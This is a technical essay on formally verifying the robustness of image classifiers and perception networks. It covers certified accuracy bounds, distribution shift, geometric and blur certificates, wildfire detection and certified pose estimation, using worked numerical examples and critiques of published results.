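A classifier is right throughout the ball around a test photograph if it has a certificate there, initial correctness and truth proximity, but the next picture from the car's camera will almost certainly lie outside that ball. At ε = 3, a new 30-by-30 picture falls inside the ball only if each of its 2,700 values is within three steps of the corresponding value in the test photograph. If the car moves slightly between two photographs of the same sign, the edges of the digits shift, and the pixels there can change by a hundred steps or more.

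*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would ideally know whether a network is locally robust in every "relevant" ball. Nobody has a formal description of which balls are relevant, so researchers usually check the balls around test inputs instead. To draw conclusions about new images, they need a property that holds for all inputs, a statistical argument from the test images, or a new certificate for each image as it arrives.

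### Local and global robustness

The most direct solution would be to prove that the classifier is locally robust everywhere. This property is called global robustness:

for all x and x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x).

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that, for any ε above zero, a classifier on real-valued inputs can be locally robust at every input only if it gives them all the same class. If two inputs have different classes, a straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The class must change between some pair of neighbouring points on that line, and the classifier isn't locally robust at either of them.

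The two-input network classifies (0.6, 0.5) as "stop" and (0.9, 0.2) as "no stop". On the line between them, the score reaches zero at (0.825, 0.275), so the network isn't robust there at any radius. The problem also arises with whole-number pixel values. Moving every value one step at a time towards its target turns any picture into any other in at most 255 stages. If the network classifies the two pictures differently, its output changes at some stage, and local robustness fails there even at ε = 1.

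A tool in VNN-COMP proves a statement about one picture, and a failure at some other picture doesn't contradict it. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". They are right, however, that no number of successful local proofs establishes global robustness.

The result also doesn't count against any particular classifier, since even a perfect one isn't globally robust.

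Fragile points include realistic pictures as well as artificial ones, such as a picture halfway between photographs of two signs, which looks like a double exposure. If a worker slowly pulls a cover over a stop sign, the camera image passes through a continuous series of real scenes. At some moment the output must change from "stop" to something else, so the images around that moment are fragile. We cannot tell from the proof how often a car encounters such images.

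Researchers have proposed weaker global properties that useful classifiers can satisfy. One requires that the scores of any two inputs within ε of each other differ by at most δ. The two-input network has this property with δ = 4ε. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in score can still change the class. Confidence-based global robustness avoids this problem by requiring a constant class only around inputs that the classifier scores with high confidence. In the two-input network, the class stays constant within ε of any input whose score is more than 4ε from zero.

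Global properties are harder to verify than local robustness because both inputs can vary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that global properties relate several runs of the network, whereas local robustness concerns the outputs reachable around one fixed input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) proposes a faster method for verifying the confidence-based property. It reports that earlier verifiers for this property handled networks with at most tens of neurons, while local tools handle thousands. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant largely avoid the difficulty because the constant applies across the whole input space.

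### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Mangal and colleagues make the statistical argument precise. Let D be the distribution of unaltered inputs. An attacker sees an input x drawn from D and adds a change δ of size at most ε, which may be random or carefully chosen. D′ is the resulting distribution of altered inputs. The certifier C is sound, and C(x) = 1 means that it approves x. The theorem is that, for every such attacker,

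accuracy on D′ ≥ certified accuracy on D.

The proof, slightly rearranged, takes four steps, where P stands for probability:

1. Accuracy on D′ is P[F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ)].
2. This equals P[F(x + δ) = F*(x)], because the true class at x + δ is the same as at x. **This step uses truth proximity.**
3. This is at least P[F(x + δ) = F*(x), F(x) = F*(x) and C(x) = 1], because adding conditions can't raise a probability.
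4. If C approves x, then F(x + δ) = F(x), so the first condition in step 3 follows from the other two. What remains is P[F(x) = F*(x) and C(x) = 1], which is the certified accuracy on D.

Mangal and colleagues also assume that inputs with different true classes lie at least 2ε apart, but truth proximity already implies this, since a picture halfway between two closer inputs would need two true classes. The worker covering the stop sign is a problem for the theorem as stated, because truth proximity fails around the moment the sign becomes unreadable. But if truth proximity fails for only a share η of all inputs, the guaranteed accuracy is at most η below the certified accuracy.

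The attacker in the theorem can be anything that changes each picture by at most ε, including sensor noise or image compression, but the original pictures must come from D. An attacker with ε = 3 can't turn a summer photograph into one with snow on the sign.

### How many test images are enough

The theorem concerns certified accuracy over the whole distribution, but a team can only measure it on a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for this step. With n independent test images, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true share by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

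t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For n = 10,000, t is about 0.012, so the invented classifier's certified accuracy of 78% implies a true value of at least about 76.8%, with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation raises this lower limit slightly, to about 77.3%. With only 100 images, t is about 0.12, and the lower limit for the same 78% falls to about 65.8%.

The calculation requires independent images. If the 10,000 images are frames from 100 drives, and frames from the same drive are nearly alike, the effective sample may be closer to 100 than to 10,000. The team must also choose the classifier before looking at the test results. If it trains ten classifiers and reports the best one, it must allow for ten chances of a lucky result, which lowers the guarantee from 76.8% to 76.4%.

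A certified accuracy applies to one trained network and may not hold after retraining. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports experiments on ten handwritten-digit networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved an average of 54.3% of 100 images robust, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks differed by 83 points.

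The same experiments tested whether networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. For digits they did, with correlations above 96%. For a dataset of Mars photographs used to detect frost, the paper gives a minimum correlation of 31.1% in one place and 45.5% in another. It interprets the low correlation as a sign that certified robustness may not carry over to new data. The evidence is weak, because at most radii the standard deviation between the Mars networks was about six percentage points, or three images out of 50, so a few unusual images could easily change their ranking. Even so, a team that picks its best network on a small test set should measure it again on new images.

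Showing that errors are rare requires far more data. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To rule out rates above one error per million images with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% at p = 0.000001, which requires about three million tests without an error. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tests. With 10,000 error-free tests, we can conclude at the same confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300.

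Certificates don't reduce these numbers. A certified ball counts as one draw from the distribution, however many pictures it contains, because they all surround one photograph. Certifying the three million test images would extend the conclusion to small changes to each new image, as in the theorem, but the team would still have to collect and label all three million.

### Certifying each picture in use

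A car can instead run the certifier on every image from its camera. Mangal and colleagues define a classifier that returns F(x) if x passes the certifier and abstains otherwise. Their theorem guarantees that an accepted input gets the same answer as its unperturbed original, although that answer can still be wrong. The guarantee holds for every input, not just inputs from D.

The certified ball now surrounds the camera image, but nobody has labelled that image, so the best available evidence that an accepted answer is correct is again statistical. On the invented test set, 97.5% of the 8,000 certified answers were correct. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 96% on accuracy for accepted inputs from the same distribution.

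An attacker can lower this share without changing any accepted answer. At (0.6, 0.5), the two-input network has a radius of 0.225, so a certifier working at ε = 0.2 accepts the input. Moving the input by 0.1 in each coordinate to (0.7, 0.4) reduces the radius to 0.125, and the certifier declines to certify it. Mangal and colleagues mention in a footnote that an adversary can exploit failed checks in this way to make a model less useful.

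With a complete certifier, an attacker can force abstention on any picture that isn't robust at 2ε. Some point within 2ε of that picture has a different class, and the picture halfway between them has both classes within ε. Suppose 5,000 of the invented classifier's correct answers are robust at 2ε. The attacker can make the car abstain on all its other correct answers, and may also be able to alter the pictures behind the 300 uncertified wrong answers so that those answers are certified. In the worst case, the car accepts 5,000 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, so 9% of accepted answers are wrong instead of 2.5%. An engineer who expects attacks should therefore also measure certified accuracy at 2ε.

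Abstention also avoids the impossibility result about global robustness. Accepted inputs with different answers are more than 2ε apart, and the system abstains in the strip between the regions where it gives different answers. As the worker covers the stop sign, the output changes from "stop" to no answer before it can change to another class. But far from that strip, the system can accept a photograph of a cat as a speed limit sign, because a certificate doesn't require the input to be a sign.

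The certifier must also be fast. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per picture to settle 80% of the cases for one small network. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 6.7 km in that time. Mangal and colleagues recommend certificates based on the Lipschitz constant because engineers can compute it before the car leaves the factory.

The program that performs this check can contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier programs for such networks were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some estimated the Lipschitz constant with power iteration, a method of repeated approximation that doesn't guarantee an upper limit. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it meets its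 specification.

### Reliability models based on cells

Certified accuracy counts each test image as either a success or a failure. A reliability model instead estimates the probability that the next input will be misclassified. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space into small cells and compute

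λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The probabilities Opᵢ come from the operational distribution, so a failure in a common situation counts for more than one in a rare situation. Dong and colleagues measure errors against the true label.

They illustrate the method with a problem set by the railway company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes. The calculation has four steps:

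1. **Choose the cells.** Points with different labels are at least about 0.004 apart, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each cell has one true label.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** They fit a smooth density to the data points, assuming that these represent the operational distribution.
3. **Estimate the errors in each cell.** They classify random points in the cell and compare the answers with the cell's label. If a cell contains data points with both labels, they cautiously count the whole cell as wrong.
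4. **Combine the cells.** They add up the weighted errors and compute an upper confidence limit.

The estimated probability of misclassification was 0.489%, with an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. This limit looks too tight, because the paper's table gives the variance of the estimate as 0.000004, and with that variance the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.9%. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the limit is wrong. In both cases, the limit covers only the uncertainty of the estimates, not the possibility that the model's assumptions are false.

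A larger problem is that the classifier's error on separate test data was 1.80%, almost four times the estimate. If the test points represent the operational distribution, this error rate is already a direct estimate of the same probability. The likely reason for the gap is that many cells contain no data. Dong and colleagues label these cells by a vote among the classifier's own answers, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong counts as having no errors. The gap was wider in a second dataset with sparser data (8.0% test error against an estimate of 0.83%) and narrower in a third with denser data (0.79% against 0.52%), as one would expect if the empty cells were the cause. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

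The space of images has too many dimensions to divide into cells like this, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the density of the compressed images. They then sample balls around the reconstructed images, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
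| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | 16.28% | 9.7% |

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within each ball. For CIFAR-10, this means random noise of up to 25 steps on every pixel value, far more than photographs usually have. The ordinary network handles such noise badly, which explains the 31.5%. For MNIST, the reconstructed digits are probably cleaner and easier than real ones. The estimates help compare how networks cope with noise, but the test error is a better guide to how often each network will misclassify an ordinary new picture.

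Training against attacks can also reduce reliability. Dong and colleagues tested a small ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. After this training, its average precision, a common score for object detectors, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

Certificates could in principle supply the values λᵢ. If a certified region with the right label fills a cell, λᵢ is zero. If it fills only part of the cell, Dong and colleagues suggest giving credit for the share it covers. For images, this share is usually negligible. A certified CIFAR-10 box with a radius of 8/255 fills about one part in 10^1,546 of a box with a radius of 0.1. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues instead used random sampling, which can estimate how often errors occur in a cell but can't prove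 that there are none.

### When the distribution changes

The test images may not represent the inputs that the system will meet. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced training data, with similar numbers of images in each class, to get good results in every class. A car meets some signs far more often than others, so the class frequencies in test data collected this way would be wrong as soon as the system was deployed.

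Conditions also change after testing. Suppose the invented classifier has a certified accuracy of 82% by day and 42% at night, and 10% of the test images show night scenes. Its overall certified accuracy is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 42% = 78%. If half of winter driving is in the dark, that figure falls to 62% in winter, well below the 76.8% that the sample supported. Every certificate is still valid, and the sampling error was calculated correctly for the original distribution. The lower-bound theorem also still holds, but its starting point is now 62%.

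When the input distribution changes like this, certified accuracy can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and certified accuracy is the probability of one event. In the winter example the distance is at least 0.4, so the certified accuracy guaranteed by this bound is at most 38%. If a new camera produces only pictures that the old one never could, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

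Tighter bounds require assumptions about how the classifier behaves between the old inputs and the new ones. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose an explicit bound on the extra error, calculated from a measure of the shift and properties of the model. The bound holds under stated conditions on the model's regularity and complexity. An engineer using such a bound on the road still needs data from the new conditions to measure the shift.

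Even after three million tests without an error, a classifier can miss its target error rate if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose it misclassifies one in 10,000 pictures of snow-covered signs and makes no other errors. If such signs make up 0.1% of the test images, its overall error rate is one in ten million, and it will probably pass. In a snowy region where they make up 10% of the images, the rate rises to one in 100,000, ten times the target.

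When certification is used on new inputs, an accepted answer still matches the answer for the unperturbed original, even if the distribution of inputs has shifted, because the theorem holds for every input. But the share of accepted answers that are correct may change, and the certifier can't detect this. A rise in abstentions might alert an engineer to the shift, but a classifier can also be wrong about unfamiliar pictures with a large gap between its scores.

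If the error rate within each cell stays the same and only the cells' frequencies change, the operator can adapt a cell-based model by updating the weights Opᵢ from unlabelled camera images. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating these weights continuously and using a detector for sudden changes. Updating the weights doesn't work for new kinds of input that fall in empty cells, because the classifier's own vote supplies the labels there.

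Some researchers try to include the expected shift in the certificate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test in which a learned model produced slanted versions of known images. Of 100 test images that the classifier got right, the verifier certified 76 against slants up to 0.1, but only 4 against slants up to 0.2. The verifier was limited to 20 minutes per image, so some of the other 96 may also have been robust. Such certificates cover larger and more realistic changes than a small pixel ball, but each one still concerns a known image, and they don't account for changes in how often different scenes occur.

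The true classes can also change. If a road authority introduces a sign that isn't among the classifier's 43 classes, the classifier will misclassify every picture of it, and no one can detect the error from labels made before the change. The certifier may accept all of these answers, since the new sign doesn't affect the network's arithmetic. To find the error, someone has to label new pictures and add the missing class.

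## Guarantees about changes in the scene and about the scene itself

A driver reads an 80 sign just as easily through thin fog, from a slight angle or with a leaf across its rim. Each of these changes moves the camera image far outside a small pixel ball, so a certificate for the ball doesn't cover the changed image. Some researchers therefore prove that the output stays the same under a physical change such as rotation or blur. Others try to prove statements about the scene itself.

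### Small changes in the scene, large changes in the pixels

Suppose three neighbouring pixels run across a thin dark stroke of the 8 and have the values 230, 30 and 230. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, they become 230, 230 and 30. Two values have changed by 200, so the ℓ∞ distance is 200, far more than a radius of 3. Small camera movements cause such shifts. If a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels turns by a tenth of a degree or moves 2 cm sideways, the image of a sign 10 metres away shifts by about one pixel.

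Other everyday changes are also large:

- **Fog** mixes every pixel with pale grey. If a fifth of the light comes from fog with a brightness of 200, a digit pixel of 30 becomes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 200 = 64, a change of 34.
- **A new viewing angle** makes the sign look narrower. Turned by 30°, a sign 30 pixels wide shrinks to 26, so its left and right edges each move by two pixels.
- **Partial occlusion** replaces pixels outright. A dark leaf in front of the white background can change a value from 230 to 60.

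A bigger ball doesn't solve the problem. An ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of at least 200 to contain the image shifted by one pixel, but changes of 100 are enough to turn an 80 with this contrast into a 30. Truth proximity therefore fails well before the ball is large enough to contain the shifted image.

### Certificates over physical parameters

Instead of a ball, a certifier can use a transformation T and a set Θ of parameter values, such as all rotations of up to 10°. The certificate then states

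for every θ in Θ: F(T(x, θ)) = F(x).

If θ is a single parameter, the images T(x, θ) form a curve in the space of all images. The curve can extend far outside the ball around x, but it contains only a tiny fraction of the images at that distance.

In the two-input network, changing the brightness adds the same amount b to both inputs. At (0.6, 0.5) their difference stays at 0.1, so h₂ stays at 0.1 and the score is 0.9 + 2b. The answer therefore stays "stop" for every b above −0.45. The pixel ball's radius was only 0.225 because the ball also had to cover cases where one input rises while the other falls.

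The transformations differ in what someone must know to compute the new image:

| Change | Example of a parameter set | How a parameter value becomes an image | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | b from −20 to 20 | Add b to every value | The image |
| Rotation in the image plane | Angle from −10° to 10° | Find where each pixel came from and average the pixels around that point | The image, and a rule for filling the corners |
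| Motion blur | Strength z from 0 to 1 | Blend the sharp image with a blurred one | The image and a blur pattern |
| Camera movement | Up to 10 cm sideways | Move each visible point by focal length × movement ÷ distance | The image and the distance of every visible point |

Camera movement is the hardest case. With the same focal length of 533 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a sign 10 metres away by 5.3 pixels, but a wall 50 metres away by only 1.1. The certifier therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. Even then, the movement may reveal things behind the sign that the original image doesn't show. If the model's distances are wrong, the certificate covers images the camera would never take and may not cover the ones it would take.

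The simplest way to bound the network's output is to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel over Θ and pass the resulting box to an ordinary certifier. This works badly for the thin stroke. When the image shifts by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1, the three values are 230, 30 + 200t and 230 − 200t. The last two always add up to 260 in a real shift, but each ranges from 30 to 230, so the box includes an image in which both are 230 and the stroke has vanished.

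Better methods track how each pixel depends on the parameter. The method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. It samples parameter values and fits piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value. It then uses a Lipschitz calculation with branch and bound to ensure that the true values never cross these bounds.

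A certifier can also treat the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. The transformation's parameter becomes the input of the combined network, which standard verifiers can then handle. Duong, Le and colleagues built the tool VeriS on this idea and describe it in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026). They use the term structural robustness to mean that the output stays the same when many input values change in a coordinated way. The change can be the same at every position, as with blur or an echo, or vary with position, as when parts of a recording speed up and slow down.

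For blur, the added layer computes x + z(Bx − x), where Bx is the fully blurred image and z is the blur strength. Duong and colleagues tested three image classifiers from VNN-COMP with 30 seconds per problem. Each row of the table covers 540 problems.

| Blur strength z | Proven | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

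With blur up to full strength, the verifier found a counterexample in more than half of the problems. According to the abstract, VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of all 5,508 specifications, which also include speech commands and heart recordings. That figure combines the 64% it proved and the 14% it refuted.

The formula for blur also leaves out some real blurs. If a blur spreads each pixel evenly over five pixels, then at z = 0.5 the centre pixel has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. The result looks like a sharp image laid over a blurred one. A camera that moves less during the exposure spreads each pixel evenly over three pixels, with weights of one third, and no value of z produces those weights. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that a single parameter can't represent every pattern.

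Widening the set of changes makes proofs harder to get. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues combine blur with independent pixel noise in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026). Across different blur angles, the verifier proved robustness in 156 to 185 cases for restricted blur alone, but in 53 to 126 for the combination. Real cameras produce both blur and noise, and a proof for blur alone doesn't cover a photograph that has both.

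Correctness still requires initial correctness, and truth proximity now has to hold over all of Θ. Truth proximity can fail here too, since a "turn right" arrow rotated by 90° becomes "ahead only". But people can check it much more easily than in a pixel ball. They can look at 21 versions of a sign, rotated from −10° to 10° in one-degree steps, and see whether it remains readable.

### Wildfire detection

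The veriFIRE project verifies a detector that Elbit Systems, a defence company, developed to find wildfires from the air with infrared cameras. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa et al., 2026) describes two networks. The first picks out suspicious spots. The second compares two successive 25-by-25-pixel frames of each spot and gives a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. The project verifies only the second network.

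For each test, Refaeli and colleagues took a pair of real frames without a fire and added an artificial fire signal t to the later frame b, giving b + αt. The signal's strength α ran from 1 to 2. They wanted the score to rise or stay level as the fire gets stronger, but verified a simpler condition:

for every α from 1 to 2: score(α) ≥ score(1).

The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases, averaging just under four minutes each. It proved the condition in 1,134 cases (56%) and found a counterexample in 877 (44%), even though the condition seems almost trivial.

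The condition is weaker than monotonicity because it compares the score at each strength only with the score at the original strength. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 still satisfies it. The condition can also fail without a missed fire, as when the score drops from 0.99 to 0.98 and the alarm still sounds.

Refaeli and colleagues also tested whether the alarm sounds no matter how the sensor blurs the fire. At long range, a young fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The spread depends on the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel and on small manufacturing differences between sensors. The score must stay at or above τ for every allowed combination of these three parameters and a fourth, intensity.

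The verifier proved this for 548 backgrounds, found a missed fire for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, even with up to four hours per query. Refaeli and colleagues had chosen the lowest intensity because random testing suggested that the network detected fires of that strength, so the 212 counterexamples show why a proof can be worth the effort. With one parameter, an engineer can learn almost as much by trying a thousand values, but trying a hundred values of each of four parameters takes a hundred million runs per background.

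The proofs apply to real fires only to the extent that the artificial fires resemble them. The sensor's manufacturer supplied the blur function as a simulation that verifiers can't process, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. The network's errors on test data were below the sensor's noise level, but nobody has proved that they stay that small for every combination of parameters. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify this network as well. The artificial fires are also fixed patterns that only get brighter, and a real fire may behave differently, for example once it produces thick smoke.

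### When the output has to follow the world

A classifier that always outputs "stop" also passes every certificate for rotation, brightness or blur. These certificates prove that the output stays the same under more realistic changes, but not that it depends on the sign.

The intensity condition in veriFIRE concerns how the score responds to the fire, but a constant score also satisfies it, because the condition forbids a response in the wrong direction without requiring any response. A constant score above τ satisfies the blur requirement as well. Still, proving the blur requirement establishes more than an ordinary certificate does. Refaeli and colleagues know that each image contains a fire, so the proof shows that the alarm is correct as well as unchanged.

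One more run of the network, on the same background without the fire, could show that the alarm in that scene depends on the fire. The alarm depends on it if the score in this run is below τ and a proof shows that the score reaches τ for every allowed form of the fire. Refaeli and colleagues set τ by measuring false alarms on flight recordings, so most backgrounds would probably score below it.

Properties about measured quantities can require the output to change. Liu, in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (2023), suggests verifying that the error of a pose estimate (position and orientation) stays bounded when the camera moves or the lighting changes. If the camera moves by one metre and the allowed error is 10 cm, a constant answer fails, because it will be wrong by at least 50 cm somewhere along the way. A network that meets this bound must track the camera's position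 within the tested range.

### Image generators in front of the network

A property about the world also needs a link from the world to the pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, obtain one by training a second network to produce the images. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. The method has four steps:

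1. Collect images with known states. Katz and colleagues took 10,000 from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. Train a generator that takes a state and two extra numbers and produces an image that looks like the collected ones. The extra numbers represent differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.
3. Train a simpler network to imitate the generator, because verifiers can't handle the original design well.
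4. Connect this network to the controller.

The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so an engineer can state a requirement in metres and degrees, for example that the aircraft must steer right when it is left of the centreline and left when it is right of it. No constant steering angle meets that requirement. Katz and colleagues used the combined network and a model of the aircraft's motion to prove that the simulated aircraft stays on the runway.

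The guarantee carries over from images to the world only if, for every state, the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver. Otherwise, the proof leaves out some of the images the controller will see. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measure it. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce for that state. They expect the two to differ somewhat, because a generator is unlikely to reproduce an image exactly. Taken literally, the guarantee may therefore not cover any of the 10,000 training images.

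An engineer could close this gap by surrounding every generated image with a pixel ball large enough to reach the training images. The verifier would then have to handle 128 more inputs, which is the difficulty the generator was meant to avoid.

A larger gap remains between the training images and a real runway. Two numbers can represent little of the variation caused by rain, low sun and skid marks, and a generator trained on one stretch of simulated runway cannot be expected to produce images of another. The small image size makes the proof easier but limits what it covers. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels and the verified grey ones had 8 × 16, a reduction from 216,000 values to 128.

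### Requirements written in words

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let users write requirements in ordinary language. One example is: "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude"). A vision-language model, which matches text to parts of an image, then draws a box around the beak. Finally, a program writes the requirement in a form that a standard verifier accepts:

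for every x′ that masks the detected box: N(x′) = N(x).

The user asked for a correct classification, but the translated formula requires only an unchanged one. If the network assigns the bird to the same wrong species with and without its beak, the verifier still reports success. The formula would require a correct classification if N(x) were replaced with the bird's true species.

The formula refers to the scene only through the box, so the box has to cover the beak. If it covers the tail instead, the verifier can still return a valid proof, but the proof will be about the tail. In tests on bird photographs, the language models identified the right object 85% to 98% of the time, but the detector's best single setting found the right region in only 55% of cases. At least one setting worked in 83% of cases, but someone has to know which one.

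Elboher and colleagues therefore ask the user to approve the box. The user then judges whether the image corresponds to the world, much like a person who labels a test photograph. This is reasonable for an engineer examining a few hundred images, but a user can't approve boxes for a car as it drives. Even a correct box only approximates occlusion, because a real twig may also cover part of the head or cast a shadow across it.

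### Certified pose estimation

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, make the most ambitious claim. They compute a set of possible camera poses from a single image of a known object, such as a road sign or runway markings, and prove that the set contains the true pose. They describe this as "guaranteeing a correct perception".

They use geometry instead of a trained network:

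1. Before use, they divide all the poses under consideration into boxes. For each box, they compute every pixel that the object could cover when seen from any pose in it.
2. When an image arrives, they discard the boxes that can't explain it.
3. In the remaining boxes, they use the positions of the object's corners to cut away poses that don't fit.

A method could satisfy the theorem by always returning every pose, so the size of the returned set matters. If two poses are so far apart that no returned set contains both, the set has to change when the camera moves from one to the other.

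Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated landings for each of three runway markings and on 138 real images of a warning sign for slow vehicles. The set of poses it returned contained the true pose every time.

| Test | Average share of the pose space returned | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runway, marking "30" | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Real sign, unprocessed images | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
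| Real sign, after noise removal | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

These small percentages can still leave a wide range of positions and orientations, because a pose has six dimensions (three for each). If the reduction were spread evenly over all six, a share of 0.16% would leave about a third of the range in each, since 0.34⁶ ≈ 0.0016, and a share of 1.17% would leave almost half. The sets may be much narrower in some directions than in others, so an engineer needs to know their width in the direction that matters, such as height above the runway.

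The theorem is much stronger than a robustness certificate because it compares the answer with the camera's actual pose, not just with another answer. It holds if the image shows the assumed object, was taken by the assumed camera, and has no more noise than the method allows. These conditions can fail in several ways.

The object may be the wrong size. A runway marking painted at 80% of its standard size looks the same from 100 metres as a standard one does from 125 metres. The method then returns poses around 125 metres and may exclude the true one. It can include tolerances for the object's shape, but they would have to cover a 20% error in size.

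Ladner and colleagues assume that the whole target is clearly visible, but they acknowledge that weather can obscure it and that an attacker can manipulate it. Their method doesn't check whether the object in view is the right one, so a smaller copy of the sign on the back of a lorry could cause an error.

The camera may also behave differently than assumed. Ladner and colleagues use an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well. They assume that noise never removes a pixel on the object's edge and changes at most 1% of all pixels in the real images, a limit they chose from experience. The method succeeded on all 138 images. If these are an independent and representative sample, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the method fails on less than about 2.1% of such images.

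The phrase "guaranteeing a correct perception" is therefore accurate only under these conditions. But engineers can check conditions like these by measuring the size of a sign and testing how a camera behaves. If no pose fits the image, the method returns an empty set, which shows that one of the assumptions is false, whereas a robustness certificate provides no such check. The method applies only to objects with a known shape, and a person or another system has to identify the object in the image.

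### Testing with realistic changes

In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) make much broader changes to the scene but prove nothing about them. They start with a requirement and images on which the network meets it. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within ten metres ahead of it in the same lane. An image generator then changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the other vehicle's colour, and the network processes the new image.

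When the network fails, a model that answers questions about images looks for what the failures have in common, and the next round explores that feature in more detail. In the driving example, changing the colour of the vehicle in front could make the network violate the requirement, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. Teal wasn't in the original list of colours to try. Among vehicle types, trucks caused the most failures. In photographs from Mars, a network meant to detect large rocks failed in a dust storm, a condition absent from the available data.

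Mozumder and colleagues define the property as holding "for every image and every feature", but they can test only the images that the generator produces. If none of the generated images of red cars causes a failure, another red car may still cause one. A certificate for rotation up to 10° rules out every failure in that range, but it does not cover teal cars.

Their tests also assume that the scene in the edited image still meets the condition in the requirement. If the generator makes the vehicle smaller as well as blue, the vehicle may appear to be more than ten metres away, and accelerating could be the right response. A person can notice this by looking at the image. A false assumption about the scene is harder to notice in a proof, because the verifier reports success and produces no image to inspect.

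## Whether certified predictions are more often correct

Certified predictions might be correct more often than uncertified ones. A certificate would then be evidence of correctness, though not proof, and researchers could measure how strong that evidence is on a labelled test set.

### How much a certificate changes the odds

In the invented test of 10,000 images, 97.5% of the certified answers are correct, against 85% of the uncertified ones (1,700 of 2,000). The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by comparing how often correct and wrong answers receive certificates:

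(7,800 / 9,500) / (200 / 500) = 0.821 / 0.4 ≈ 2.05.

Before the certifier runs, the odds that an answer is correct are 9,500 to 500, or 19 to 1. A certificate multiplies these odds by 2.05, which gives 39 to 1 (7,800 to 200). A failed check multiplies the original odds by (1,700 / 9,500) / (300 / 500), about 0.30, which gives 5.7 to 1. A failed check is therefore stronger evidence of an error than a certificate is of a correct answer. The numbers in the table are invented, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

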